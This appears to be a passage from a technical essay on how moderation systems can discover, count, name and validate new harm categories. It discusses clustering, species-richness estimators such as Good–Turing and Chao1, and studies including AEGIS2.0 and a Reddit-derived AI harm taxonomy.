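Clustering the items within each label could reduce the work. Wang and colleagues' pictures of the plant embeddings show clear clusters for several new species, even for methods that classified only about 17% of new specimens correctly. The embeddings separated those species, but the classifiers did not use that separation. Loan advertisements labelled as gambling might likewise form a visible cluster among the 5,000 posts with that label. If they were labelled benign instead, they would be harder for a reviewer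 to notice among the thousands of harmless subjects in 990,000 posts.

An operator could instead correct for the bias by subtracting a penalty from the benign logit. Suppose 70 of the 100 loan advertisements pass as benign, and a penalty recovers half of them while moving 1% of benign posts into new groups. Reviewers would receive 35 more loan advertisements and about 9,900 harmless posts. A smaller penalty on confident predictions, as in An and colleagues' method, would keep many of the harmless posts out of review, along with any loan advertisement that the classifier labels benign with high confidence.

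Retraining can make either mistake permanent. If the operator adds the monitor's own verdicts to the next training set, the 700 advertisements that Monitor B passed become examples of benign content, and the next version will classify such loans as harmless with more confidence. Monitor A's successor would keep blocking loan advertisements, but would wrongly label them as gambling. The operator can avoid much of this by training only on verdicts that a person has checked, as long as the checks include a sample of the posts that the monitor passed.

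## Estimating how many harm categories there are

K-means needs the number of clusters as an input, and a classifier for category discovery needs a fixed number of outputs. In the one-dimensional example, the two loan advertisements formed their own group with three clusters but joined the gambling group with two. Researchers usually supply the true number in their experiments, but the operator of a monitor doesn't know it.

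For discovery, underestimating the number of categories does more damage than overestimating it. With too few clusters, a new category such as illegal loans shares a cluster with a familiar one, and a reviewer may never notice it. With too many, the software may split illegal loans into weekly loans, payday loans and loans against identity cards. A reviewer can quickly merge these after reading a few posts from each cluster, although the extra clusters take time to read and some may fall below a minimum size.

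### Scoring only the labelled items

Vaze and colleagues use the known categories to estimate the total number:

1. Choose a number k and run ordinary k-means on all the items, labelled and unlabelled, ignoring the labels.
2. Match clusters to known categories one to one, so that as many labelled items as possible are correct.
3. Count a labelled item as wrong if its cluster or its category has no match.
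4. Repeat with other values of k and keep the one with the highest accuracy.

Accuracy on the labelled items should peak when the number of clusters matches the true number of categories, because too many clusters would split known categories and too few would merge them. A search algorithm saves time by trying only some of the cluster counts between the number of known categories and 1,000.

The number of labeled categories is known exactly, so any error in the estimated total is an error in the number of new categories. The last column below shows the error as it applies to new categories.

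| Images | Known | True total | Estimate | Error in total | Error in new categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 80 | 100 | 100 | 0% | 0% |
| ImageNet-100 | 50 | 100 | 109 | +9% | +18% |
| Birds | 100 | 200 | 231 | +16% | +31% |
| Cars | 98 | 196 | 230 | +17% | +35% |
| Plant specimens (Herbarium 19) | 341 | 683 | 520 | −24% | −48% |

The method therefore missed almost half of the new plant species. The problem would be worse for a monitor with 20 known harms and 2 missing ones, because a 10% error in estimating the total of 22 could double the estimated number of missing harms or reduce it to zero.

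Vaze and colleagues point out that many of the bird, car and plant categories look alike. When categories overlap in the embedding, splitting or merging their clusters changes the accuracy only slightly, so the peak is hard to locate. The plant collection also has many species with few specimens. K-means tends to merge these into larger groups, as it did with the rare loan advertisements among ordinary posts, and the accuracy barely falls because rare species contribute few labelled items.

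### A harm that leaves the score unchanged

In the one-dimensional example, with two labelled posts about gambling and two about drugs, the 2022 method gives these scores:

| Clusters | Best grouping | Labelled posts correct |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Loans join gambling | 4 of 4 |
| 3 | Loans have their own cluster | 4 of 4 |
| 4 | Gambling or drugs also splits | 3 of 4 |
| 5 | Gambling and drugs both split | 2 of 4 |

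Two clusters score as well as three, so the method can't show whether the new category exists. It rules out numbers that are too high, but it detects a number that is too low only if known categories start to merge. In the bird dataset, half of the species are known and many resemble each other, so using too few clusters will force some known species together. If the only missing category is one rare harm in a large pool, the known categories may not merge.

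The benign category also causes a problem because it counts as a single known category, so only one cluster can match it. If ordinary marketplace posts form 50 equal clusters by product, the method counts 98% of the labelled benign posts as wrong. It will therefore select so few clusters that bicycles, phones and furniture share one, and the loan advertisements may well be in it too. An operator could avoid this by leaving benign posts out of the score or labelling them by subject.

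### Later estimates

Ma and colleagues add a second measurement that would break the tie in the example. For each candidate number K, they train their classifier briefly and compute

score(K) = a · Π_k (c_k · u_k)

where a is the accuracy on labelled items, c_k is the average embedding of the labelled members of known category k, and u_k is the average embedding of the unlabelled items that the classifier puts there. When K is too high, some labelled items move to spare outputs and a falls. When K is too low, new items crowd into the known categories and pull u_k away from c_k. With two clusters in the example, the labelled gambling posts average 1.5, but the unlabelled posts in the same cluster (at 1.5, 5 and 5.2) average 3.9. With three clusters, both averages are 1.5.

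This gave better estimates for the difficult datasets: 211 bird categories, 205 car categories and 603 plant species. The method still missed 80 of the 342 new plant species. Its results also depend on how long the classifier trains before the measurement.

| Passes through the data | Birds (true number 200) | Plants (true number 683) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 180 | 571 |
| 3 (default) | 211 | 603 |
| 5 | 221 | 670 |
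| 7 | 235 | 724 |

The best setting would be two passes for birds, which give an estimate of 205, and five passes for plants, but nobody could have identified these settings without the true numbers. The four methods that Ma and colleagues compare give estimates ranging from 172 to 236 for the same birds.

Estimates for video were often much too low. In *Video-based Generalized Category Discovery via Memory-Guided Consistency-Aware Contrastive Learning*, Zhang, Pu and colleagues (2025) estimated 134 categories for a dataset with 174 kinds of action, and 92 for one with 127 bird species. Their estimate for a second bird dataset was close, at 103 when there were 100 categories. They suggest that very similar categories caused the large errors.

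Overall accuracy can hide a wrong estimate of the number of categories. On videos of 127 species, the baseline grouped about 33% of videos correctly with 92 clusters and 32% with the true number. But with only 92 clusters, at least 35 species had no cluster of their own, so their accuracy was zero. Anyone who tests these methods on harms should also report how many of the hidden categories have a recognisable cluster.

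The results for text are more encouraging. An and colleagues estimated 77.7 intents for BANKING (the true number is 77), 64 for HWU64 (64) and 148 for CLINC (150). Using the estimate for HWU64 instead of the true number lowered accuracy on new intents by less than one point. But three quarters of the intents were already known, which left only 16 new ones in HWU64, and the estimate varied by about two between runs. The technique starts with too many clusters and drops the small ones. This works when intents have similar numbers of examples, but on a monitor's traffic it would drop the rare harms first.

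### What a wrong number costs

A monitor would repeat its search as new traffic arrived. Dai and Chauhan (2025), in *Continual Generalized Category Discovery*, study a version of the task in which unlabelled images arrive in five sessions, each with some new categories. In their main experiments the model knows how many to expect. In an extension, they estimate the number with the silhouette score, which for each item is

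s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the item's average distance to the rest of its own cluster and b its average distance to the nearest other cluster. The best number of clusters is the one with the highest average score. This needs no labels, but it favours compact, well-separated groups, and harms may not form such groups.

Having to estimate the number lowered overall accuracy after the last session by 5.66 points on average. The loss on that session's new categories was much larger for two of the four datasets:

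| Images | New categories, number given | New categories, number estimated |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 75.7% | 56.8% |
| TinyImageNet | 62.2% | 60.6% |
| ImageNet-100 | 80.4% | 79.8% |
| Birds | 54.4% | 25.6% |

In the first session, accuracy on new birds was higher with the estimated number (60.9%) than with the true one (55.5%). Using the estimate hurt accuracy in later sessions, perhaps because the groups from one session become known categories in the next. A monitor that added its own clusters to the taxonomy every month could build up errors in the same way, unless people checked the clusters first.

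### Is there a true number?

The researchers could measure these errors because someone had already divided the images into 200 species or 196 car models. No such number exists for harms. Vaze and colleagues note that the same cars could be sorted by manufacturer or by model, and they accept that more or less specific labels would lead to a different estimate. Their method therefore estimates the number of categories that are about as broad as the known ones. A marketplace that starts with "drugs" and "gambling" should get a lower number than one that starts with "cannabis", "cocaine", "online casinos" and "sports betting", even if their traffic is identical.

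Published harm taxonomies support this argument. The third column below shows where illegal lending would probably go, judging by the category names.

| Taxonomy | Categories | Likely place for illegal lending |
|---|---|---|
| AILuminate, merged | 7 | Illicit acts |
| BELLS-O | 11 | Illegal activities |
| AILuminate | 12 | Non-violent crimes |
| Roblox | 25 | Cheating and scams, or illegal and regulated goods and activities |

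At the high end, the Opir taxonomy has 996 labels. The counts differ mainly because developers have different products, training data and preferences for granularity, not because some have encountered more harms. Waibl and colleagues wanted BELLS-O to cover as much as possible with a manageable number of categories, and rejected one taxonomy with more than 50 as too granular. Cruz Filho and colleagues merged the 12 hazards in AILuminate, a safety benchmark from MLCommons, into seven, partly because some, such as weapons, had too little public training data to support a separate category. They also left out code interpreter abuse because their product can't run code. Roblox's list, which Nandwana and colleagues describe, includes profanity, religious content and paid random items. These matter on a gaming platform with many young users, but other developers may not consider them harms.

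A single taxonomy can also mix broad and narrow categories. Waibl and colleagues complain that some taxonomies have multiple entries for cyberattacks but put assault, drug offences and harassment in one. If the known categories are that uneven, they don't show how broad the new ones should be. The estimated number of categories would then depend on which part of the taxonomy had the most labelled examples.

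Each taxonomy in the table could also cover illegal lending without a new category. A perfect estimator that started from one of them might correctly estimate that no categories were missing, even if nobody at the company had heard of the lenders. Wu and colleagues' list of 12 illicit trades is narrower in this area, so usury counted as a new category in their study.

Harm categories can still be counted once an operator defines what makes two harms separate. Biologists count species this way, even though they disagree about where one species ends and another begins. An operator could treat two harms as separate categories if they call for different responses. Loan sharks and unlicensed lending apps would then be one category if the same team handles both in the same way, and two if one case goes to the police and the other to a financial regulator. With a written rule, two reviewers can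 check whether they reach the same count, and the operator can compare counts from one quarter to the next.

This reply seems right, but it doesn't solve the problem for clustering methods, because nothing in an embedding indicates which team handles a case. The estimate would match the operator's rule only if the known categories already followed that rule and the embedding reflected the same distinctions. Clustering at several levels may be more practical. Zhang and colleagues do this during training, using the full number of clusters, half of it, a quarter and so on. They treat two videos as more alike the more often they fall in the same cluster. A reviewer could similarly look for groups of posts that stay together at every level, without settling on one number of clusters.

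### Estimating what nobody has seen yet

Clustering can at best count the categories present in the pool. Ecologists have estimators for the number of species missing from a sample, such as a catch of butterflies. These estimators use only a count of how often each species has appeared, so they don't need embeddings.

Suppose reviewers have sorted 400 reports of harm into 12 types. Five types appear once, three appear twice and the other four are common. The Good–Turing estimate of the unseen mass, which is the probability that the next report belongs to a type nobody has seen, is

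f₁ / n = 5 / 400 = 1.25%

where f₁ is the number of types that appear once and n is the number of reports. To see why, imagine setting aside each report in turn and asking whether its type appears among the other 399. It is absent for exactly five of the 400. At this rate, reviewers would expect to read about 80 more reports before finding a new type.

The Chao1 estimator gives a lower bound on the number of types:

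S ≥ S_obs + f₁² / (2 f₂) = 12 + 25 / 6 ≈ 16

where S_obs is the number of types seen so far and f₂ the number that appear twice. If type i appears λᵢ times on average, and its count follows a Poisson distribution, the expected numbers of types that appear zero times, once and twice are

F₀ = Σ e^(−λᵢ), F₁ = Σ λᵢ e^(−λᵢ), F₂ = ½ Σ λᵢ² e^(−λᵢ)

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives F₁² ≤ 2 F₀ F₂, so F₀ is at least F₁² / (2 F₂). Chao1 replaces the expected counts with the observed ones. The result is only a lower bound because any number of extremely rare types could exist without affecting the observed counts.

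The estimates still depend on how finely harms are divided into types. For example, a reviewer might decide that loan sharks and unlicensed lending apps, two types that each appear once, are the same thing.

| Decision | Types seen | Appear once | Appear twice | Unseen mass | Chao1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original sorting | 12 | 5 | 3 | 1.25% | 16.2 |
| Merge two types that appear once | 11 | 3 | 4 | 0.75% | 12.1 |
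| Split one type that appears twice | 13 | 7 | 2 | 1.75% | 25.3 |

One decision about two reports can move the lower bound from 16 to 12 or 25. Labelling mistakes can also move it. If a language model labels the reports and gives four ordinary ones each its own odd label, there seem to be 16 types, nine of which occur only once, and Chao1 rises to 29.5.

### Why harms break the assumptions

Both estimators assume that observations are independent random draws from a fixed set of types, each with a constant frequency. This is roughly true of butterfly catches but not of harm reports.

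If an illegal lender posts the same advertisement 20 times, a type that would have appeared once appears 20 times, and both estimates fall although nothing has been discovered. Counting each account once would help, but not if the lender posts each copy from a different account. Adversaries also change their behaviour when a monitor starts to catch them, so the frequencies don't stay constant. If they learn to write advertisements that look lawful, their posts may never reach the reviewers. The 1.25% applies to the next report, not the next post, so it doesn't cover harms that go unreported because nobody can recognise them.

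Newly invented harms are an even clearer exception. Before chatbots could run code, the probability of a report about code interpreter abuse was zero, and no calculation on earlier reports could have predicted that abuse. The estimates describe the mix of harms when the reports came in. Still, an operator could recalculate the unseen mass every month, since an unexpected rise would suggest that the mix had changed, even if the figure was unreliable.

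How people collect reports also affects which types appear. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) compares a ranking of security risks by OWASP, a software security organisation, with a large collection of incidents. More than a third of the labelled incidents, 2,394 in all, fell outside the taxonomy, including wrongful identifications by facial recognition and discrimination by hiring tools. The paper attributes this to the collection method. Keyword searches of vulnerability databases returned anything that mentioned AI, and another source covered AI harms of every kind. Different keywords would have produced a different set of rare types and a different estimate of how many were missing.

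Published applications of these estimators to AI harms or failures are hard to find. *NOVA* (2026) cites much of the literature on the estimators, including a study of how many words Shakespeare knew, but it is about the limits of knowledge discovery through AI rather than harm.

Roblox's test set allows a rough trial because the full list of categories is known. The 892 harmful examples that Nandwana and colleagues collected cover 22 of the 25 categories. One category (intellectual property violations) appears once, and one (paid random items) appears twice. Good–Turing puts the unseen mass at 0.1%, and Chao1 gives 22 + 1/2 = 22.5 categories. This lower bound is correct, but it suggests that the set is nearly complete, although it has no examples of religious content, promotional offers or harmful off-platform behaviour. The examples came from people deliberately attacking a language model,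 so the counts reflect what they chose to try. A fairer trial would take a random sample of reports from a platform whose full list of categories is known, and check how well estimates from the first few hundred reports predict the categories that appear later.

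## Naming a new category and deciding that it is a harm

Even with the right number of clusters, the marketplace operator has only numbered groups of posts. Moderators need more than that before they can act. For illegal lending, the stages would look like this:

| Stage | Example | What it lets people do |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster number | Cluster 37 | Retrieve the posts that the software grouped |
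| Name | "Illegal lending" | Tell a colleague roughly what the posts are about |
| Definition | Offers of loans from unlicensed lenders or on unlawful terms, excluding lawful offers from licensed lenders | Decide whether the next post belongs |
| Policy category | The definition, a decision to block such posts, and a way to appeal | Enforce a rule |

Success at one stage doesn't guarantee success at the next. "Loan offers" would be an accurate name for a cluster that mixes licensed and illegal lenders, but moderators couldn't enforce it as a category. "Second-hand bicycles" is a clear name and would be easy to define, but nobody would adopt it as a harm category.

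### Why discovery methods stop at a number

Labelled posts give some of a discovery model's outputs a fixed meaning, such as gambling, but nothing does this for the new ones. If π is any renumbering of the new categories, then

L(π ∘ f) = L(f)

where f is the model and L is its loss on unlabelled posts. Swapping clusters 37 and 52 leaves the loss unchanged, so training cannot give either number a meaning. Wang and colleagues, whose work on semantic mismapping starts from this fact, call the new indices exchangeable.

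Researchers avoid this problem in experiments by using Hungarian matching, but that requires the true labels, which a monitor doesn't have for a harm nobody has identified. *PANDAS* (2024), a method for finding new kinds of objects in images, is scored using this matching. The paper acknowledges that labels for new categories may be impossible to collect in practice, and also tries using a vision-language model to name them.

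Other methods treat naming as part of the task. In *What's in a Name?* (2023), the model must name each image's category from a large dictionary. That suits photographs of familiar things, but a new harm may not have an established name yet. *Generalized Category Discovery with Large Language Models in the Loop* (An, Shi and colleagues, 2023) presents a system called Loop, in which a language model reads the few texts nearest the centre of each new cluster and writes a name. Loop's use of the language model cost an average of $0.40 per dataset.

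Names written this way depend on the clusters. Loop correctly grouped 87% of texts with new intents on CLINC but only 67% on BANKING. As with Clio's titles, the name of a large cluster may not reflect a rare harm inside it.

### Writing labels first and grouping them afterwards

Wu and colleagues reverse the order, labeling posts before grouping them. Mistral first reads each promotional post and writes a short free-form label for the illicit activity, such as "luxury-goods-counterfeit" or "live-streaming-sex". A language model then receives the complete list of labels, groups them by the underlying activity, and writes a name and a short summary for each group.

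Wu and colleagues chose this design after ordinary clustering failed. DBSCAN, an algorithm that looks for dense regions of embeddings, put hacking, counterfeiting and fraud in one cluster and surrogacy, gambling and pornography in another. They explain that embeddings capture general similarity in wording but miss finer distinctions between trades. Illicit advertisements presumably share a lot of wording, such as promises of discretion and requests to get in touch. Writing a label removes most of this shared wording and keeps what the seller is offering. The comparison is weak evidence against clustering in general, because the paper gives no settings or scores for it and DBSCAN merges clusters readily if its distance threshold is too loose.

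The researchers tried two prompts for the first stage.

| Prompt | Different labels | New categories after merging |
|---|---|---|
| Lists the known categories, but allows new ones | 197 | 2 |
| Gives no list | 2,909 | 8 |

The list cut the number of labels by 93% and the number of new categories by three quarters, even though the prompt explicitly allowed the model to propose a new name. This is anchoring, in which an initial suggestion pulls later answers towards it. It resembles known-class bias in trained classifiers, but here the prompt alone caused it.

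Some of the difference may not be error. If the list includes fraud and a post offers a loan with hidden weekly interest, "fraud" is a defensible answer. Software piracy, one of the eight new categories, could reasonably go under counterfeit goods. The known taxonomy also had a catch-all category called "others". If the prompt included it, the model could easily have used it instead of inventing a name. A model without a list also sets how broad or narrow its categories are, so it might produce extra categories even from traffic that contained no new harms.

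A controlled version of the experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers would remove a known category such as gambling from the list, then count how many gambling posts still received a label that meant gambling. Since they would already know the data contained gambling, a low count would be a clear failure.

Until someone runs that test, an operator would do well to withhold the list during labelling and compare the merged groups with it only at the end. Withholding it makes merging harder, since the open prompt produced about 360 labels for every new category, compared with about 100 for the other prompt. Merging can also lose a harm, because the second model works from the labels and not the posts. For example, the new category disappears if the model folds "usury" into "financial fraud".

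Wu and colleagues judged the eight categories only qualitatively, describing them as coherent and relevant to moderation. They report no agreement between raters, error rate or number of posts per category, and they name only usury, illegal immigration and software piracy. They also prompted the model to name the illicit activity in each post, which assumes that there is one. The same model had wrongly classified some benign posts as illicit in the unseen-category experiment, so some labels probably describe lawful businesses. The result shows that free-form labelling can surface a missing category, but not how often the categories it surfaces are right.

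### Letting annotators write their own category

People can also name new harm categories when they label training data. *AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset that NVIDIA built for training safety classifiers. Twelve annotators sorted conversations into 12 core harm categories, with at least three annotators per conversation. If a conversation was unsafe but fitted none of the 12, they chose "Other", then picked from suggested further categories or wrote their own, along with an explanation.

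The team later standardised these answers into nine more categories:

- fraud and deception
- malware
- manipulation
- copyright, trademark and plagiarism
- unauthorised advice
- politics, misinformation and conspiracy
- high-risk government decision-making
- illegal activity
- immoral or unethical content

Ghosh and colleagues say that the free-text field revealed "at least 9 more categories", though each had few examples. This is good evidence that such a field catches gaps in a taxonomy, and it takes little effort to add. But the annotators had suggestions to choose from, which may anchor people as well as models, so it is unclear how many of the nine they would have thought of themselves. "Illegal activity" and "immoral or unethical" are also so broad that they are new catch-alls.

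The annotators could notice harms only in the conversations they received. The prompts came from existing datasets, several of which researchers had built to provoke unsafe answers. A field like this would be more useful for discovery if annotators also saw a random sample of live traffic.

Ghosh and colleagues tested whether the nine names helped a classifier. They trained the same model on the same examples and safe or unsafe labels, changing only the list of categories. The longer list raised average F1 on four tests from 0.787 to 0.803. When the training data also included examples of a chatbot refusing harmful requests, the shorter list did slightly better, at 0.813 against 0.808. The new names did not reliably improve detection, though they may have been useful to people reading the verdicts.

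### A taxonomy built from complaints

A much larger attempt appeared in October 2026. Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Move Fast and Mend Things*, built a taxonomy of AI harms from Reddit, using Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite at every stage:

1. The model read 5.7 million posts from 1,000 Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026, and classified 575,000 of them as describing an AI harm.
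2. It summarised each of these posts and extracted short concepts, such as "API token leaks", for a total of 1.6 million.
3. It merged the concepts in batches of 200, over repeated rounds, until about 43,000 remained.
4. It received the 20,000 most common ones in a single prompt and organised them into 12 categories with 47 subcategories, each with a definition.

The whole analysis cost about $3,500. The researchers deliberately did not show the model any existing taxonomy when it built the hierarchy, so the design is similar to Wu and colleagues' open prompt.

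They then compared the Reddit taxonomy with that of MIT's AI Risk Repository, which experts compiled from published work. The Reddit taxonomy covered 13 of the 24 MIT entries fully and 8 partly. The three it missed were the concentration of power, environmental harm, and AI welfare and rights. It also included harms with no direct equivalent in the MIT list, such as users' grief when a company changes or withdraws an AI companion, which about 8,500 posts described.

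Rediscovering more than half of an expert list suggests that the groups are not arbitrary. But Gemini was presumably trained on a great deal of writing about AI risk, including published taxonomies, so the test is easier than it looks.

Rowe and colleagues found some posts on the topics that the taxonomy missed or covered only partly, but too few to give those topics their own entries. The last step also discarded the rarest 23,000 of the 43,000 merged concepts, and a new harm is usually rare at first. The method therefore seems better at finding widespread complaints that experts have overlooked than at detecting new harms early.

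Rowe and colleagues do argue that their pipeline is fast. Their data showed a surge in posts about companion grief within days of OpenAI replacing GPT-4o in August 2025, and another within days of its permanent retirement in February 2026. However, the pipeline derived the category from all 18 months of posts, so the surges show only when people complained. A fairer test would build the taxonomy from posts up to July 2025, then measure how soon the pipeline proposed the new category.

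The filter in the first step also made more mistakes than its reported scores suggest. The researchers checked 50 posts that it had flagged and 50 that it had not, and reported 70% precision and 97% recall. At that precision, about 170,000 of the 575,000 flagged posts do not describe an AI harm. The recall figure matches one missed harm among the 50 unflagged posts. But unflagged posts made up nine tenths of the full collection, so missing one in 50 of them would mean about 100,000 missed posts and a recall nearer 80%. One error is too few to make either recall figure reliable.

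Unlike a monitor's usual traffic, many of these posts come from the people affected. A borrower's complaint may describe in detail the threats that an illegal lender's advertisement leaves out. The taxonomy has a subcategory for predatory lending and automated debt collection harassment. An operator who clustered users' complaints with the posts being monitored might discover harms that look ordinary in those posts.

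### Testing a name

A fluent name can seem convincing to someone who has read a few well-chosen posts, even if it fits the category poorly. This risk applies to Clio's cluster titles and to labels from any of the systems above. An operator can test a name and its definition by checking whether independent raters agree on which posts belong, whether a second model can find those posts from the definition alone, and whether the definition excludes similar posts that don't belong.

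For the test with raters, two people apply the definition to the same posts without seeing each other's answers or the model's. Raw agreement is misleading for a rare harm. Suppose each rater marks 10 of 1,000 posts as illegal lending, but only 5 posts are on both lists. They agree on 990 posts, or 99%. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) = (0.99 − 0.9802) / (1 − 0.9802) ≈ 0.49

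where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if each rater had marked 10 posts at random. A simpler check is that of the 15 posts that either rater marked, both marked only a third. The definition evidently needs work.

The test with a second model checks whether the definition is enough by itself to identify members of the category. A model that took no part in the discovery receives the definition and a mixed pool of posts, and tries to find the members. The operator should compare its answers with members that people have confirmed, since the original cluster may contain mistakes. Running the test with the name alone is also worthwhile. Ghosh and colleagues found that full category descriptions were not consistently better than a list of names, probably because the underlying model already knew what the names meant. If the second model does as well with only the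 name "illegal lending", its success with the definition is little evidence that the definition is good.

A random pool contains few harmless posts that resemble the harmful ones, so a model can have high precision without telling the two apart. Suppose a pool has 100 illegal loan advertisements and 900 random posts, 5 of which are lawful loan advertisements. A model that flags every loan advertisement finds all 100 illegal ones with a precision of 95%. Adding another 100 lawful loan advertisements to the pool lowers its precision to 49%.

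Real definitions fail in this way. Wu and colleagues combined two datasets, one with a category called "Illegal Surrogacy" and the other with one called "surrogacy". The merged category kept the shorter name, and its definition became "Content related to surrogate mothers and gestational surrogacy". A lawful clinic's advertisement or a newspaper article about surrogacy fits that definition.

Rowe and colleagues' taxonomy gives every subcategory a boundary. The boundary for predatory lending excludes ordinary subscription disputes, a related subject in complaints about AI, but does not mention licensed lenders, the related subject that matters most on the marketplace. The subcategory also covers only lending apps that harass borrowers automatically, so it leaves out a loan shark who keeps borrowers' identity cards. An operator who borrows a definition from another taxonomy should therefore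 redraw its boundaries for the new setting.

None of the three studies ran all of these tests on newly discovered categories.

| Study | Independent raters | Second model, given the definition | Similar posts that don't belong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Ghosh and colleagues | About 74% agreement, over the whole dataset | F1 of 0.70 to 0.90 on four categories that people wrote | Permitted prompts in the same test |
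| Rowe and colleagues | Agreement on 72% of posts when checking the model's labels | 89% precision, but with the same model | Boundaries written, not tested separately |

Ghosh and colleagues came closest to the test with a second model. They wrote definitions for financial, legal and medical advice, and for sexual or otherwise unsuitable requests to image generators, then gave them to a classifier that had not trained on them. The definition of financial advice, for example, forbids personal recommendations but permits general information about investing, and the test prompts included both kinds. F1 was 0.90 for medical advice and 0.72 for financial advice. Further training on keeping a chatbot to its assigned topic raised these scores to 0.94 and 0.75. The test prompts were synthetic, which probably made them easier than real ones, and the training data already had examples of "unauthorised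 advice".

In Rowe and colleagues' study, two researchers reviewed 129 labels that the model had assigned to 60 posts. Starting from the model's answers could have anchored their judgments. It also meant they could find wrong labels but not missing ones, so the study measured precision but not recall. Their agreement was low, at 72%, which Rowe and colleagues attribute partly to vague posts and partly to the fluid boundaries of the harms themselves.

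### The argument that data cannot establish a harm

Suppose a category passes all of these tests. Raters agree on its members, a second model finds them, and lawful neighbours stay out. It could still be a category of bicycles. This suggests a general argument:

1. Clustering shows which posts are similar.
2. Whether a group of posts is harmful depends on what they lead to, and on norms about which effects are acceptable.
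3. Similarity between posts settles neither the effects nor the norms.

Someone therefore has to supply a judgement before a cluster can become a harm category.

Even the grouping depends on its purpose. Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Open Ad-hoc Categorization with Contextualized Feature Learning*, show that a photograph of a child drinking in a bedroom belongs under "drinking" if the categories are actions and under "residential area" if they are locations. Their system, OAK, infers the intended grouping from a few labelled examples. On photographs with three such groupings, it got all three labels right 70% of the time, compared with 52% for the 2022 clustering method.

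Differences in norms are harder to handle. If one country allows paid surrogacy and another bans it, a classifier must judge identical advertisements from clinics in the two countries differently, and it cannot learn the laws by clustering the advertisements.

Some data does contain judgements about harm. Reddit users write that an AI tool deceived them or exposed their medical records, and a model can learn from such posts that people regard these things as harmful, but the judgements come from the people who wrote the posts. A platform also can't decide what to prohibit from complaints alone. Rowe and colleagues define harm broadly, as a setback to someone's interests, autonomy or lived experience, and include serious anxieties about AI. Their taxonomy therefore has a subcategory for friction over subscriptions and paywalls, and the broad category "User Frustration and Dissatisfaction"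 applies to 45% of the posts. The researchers regard many of these as routine product complaints, which a safety classifier would flag if it adopted the whole taxonomy.

### Can a model supply the judgement?

A stronger reply is that a language model draws on its training text as well as the posts, and that text includes laws, court reports, complaints and arguments about right and wrong. When Mistral labelled posts as usury, nobody had given it usury as a category of harm or mentioned usury at all. The judgement came from its training. A current model could also draft a definition, cite the relevant law and explain who is likely to suffer.

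This reply works against the claim that a person must judge every cluster from scratch. An operator could write one general rule, such as "credit offers that would be illegal where the borrower lives", and have a model apply it to each new cluster. The operator would set the norm in advance, and the model would work out what it implies for practices the operator had never considered. People would then review proposed harms instead of searching for them, the role Wu and colleagues also foresee for analysts.

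The logical point still holds, because the norms came from people, through the rule, the training text and the developer's choices about how to train the model. Using several models doesn't necessarily make the judgement more independent either. Ghosh and colleagues had a "jury" of three language models judge whether chatbot responses were safe. They chose the models and the prompt wording partly by how closely the verdicts matched those of WildGuard, another safety classifier. A jury selected this way will tend to label the same things harmful as WildGuard does, and to miss the same harms.

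A model's judgement is probably less reliable when a practice is new and its norms are unsettled. For example, people disagree about what a company owes to users who grow attached to a chatbot, and some of the Reddit users who missed GPT-4o asked only for a choice of tone. A model can summarise that disagreement, but its training text contains no settled answer.

### What people still have to decide

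The first decision is whose norms apply. A marketplace that operates in several countries may need different rules on surrogacy, gambling and interest rates, or may apply one strict rule in every country. Some choices have nothing to do with law. NVIDIA made two changes that no pattern in the conversations required. It separated harassment from hate to match its "organizational values" and because it expected some customers to want to moderate narrower categories separately. It also added confessions to its category for criminal planning because someone might admit a real crime to a chatbot.

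Someone must also decide what to do with doubtful cases. NVIDIA's annotators could mark a conversation "Needs Caution" when they lacked the context to call it safe or unsafe, and this was the majority label for 3,840 (13%) of the 29,048 conversations and prompts that people annotated. Ghosh and colleagues counted all of these as safe in their experiments. The consequences of a mistake depend on the product, and they suggest that a gaming company might accept dark humour that a business product would block.

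The list of harms depends partly on who supplies the judgements. All 12 of NVIDIA's annotators lived in the United States. Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated. Over 70% of the posts Rowe and colleagues analysed concerned harm to the person who wrote the post. Harms to people who don't post, or harms spread thinly across a society, will rarely form a large group of complaints. Borrowers who fear their lender may not complain anywhere, so the operator might have to ask a debt charity or a regulator instead of waiting for reports.

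Finally, adopting a category commits the operator to a response. For illegal lending, a model could propose the name, write the definition and collect examples within minutes. The operator would still have to choose between blocking every doubtful loan advertisement and asking each lender for a licence number. Blocking would shut out lawful lenders, while checking licences would take staff time and leave some illegal advertisements visible during the checks. Someone at the marketplace has to make that choice and answer to the lenders and borrowers it affects.
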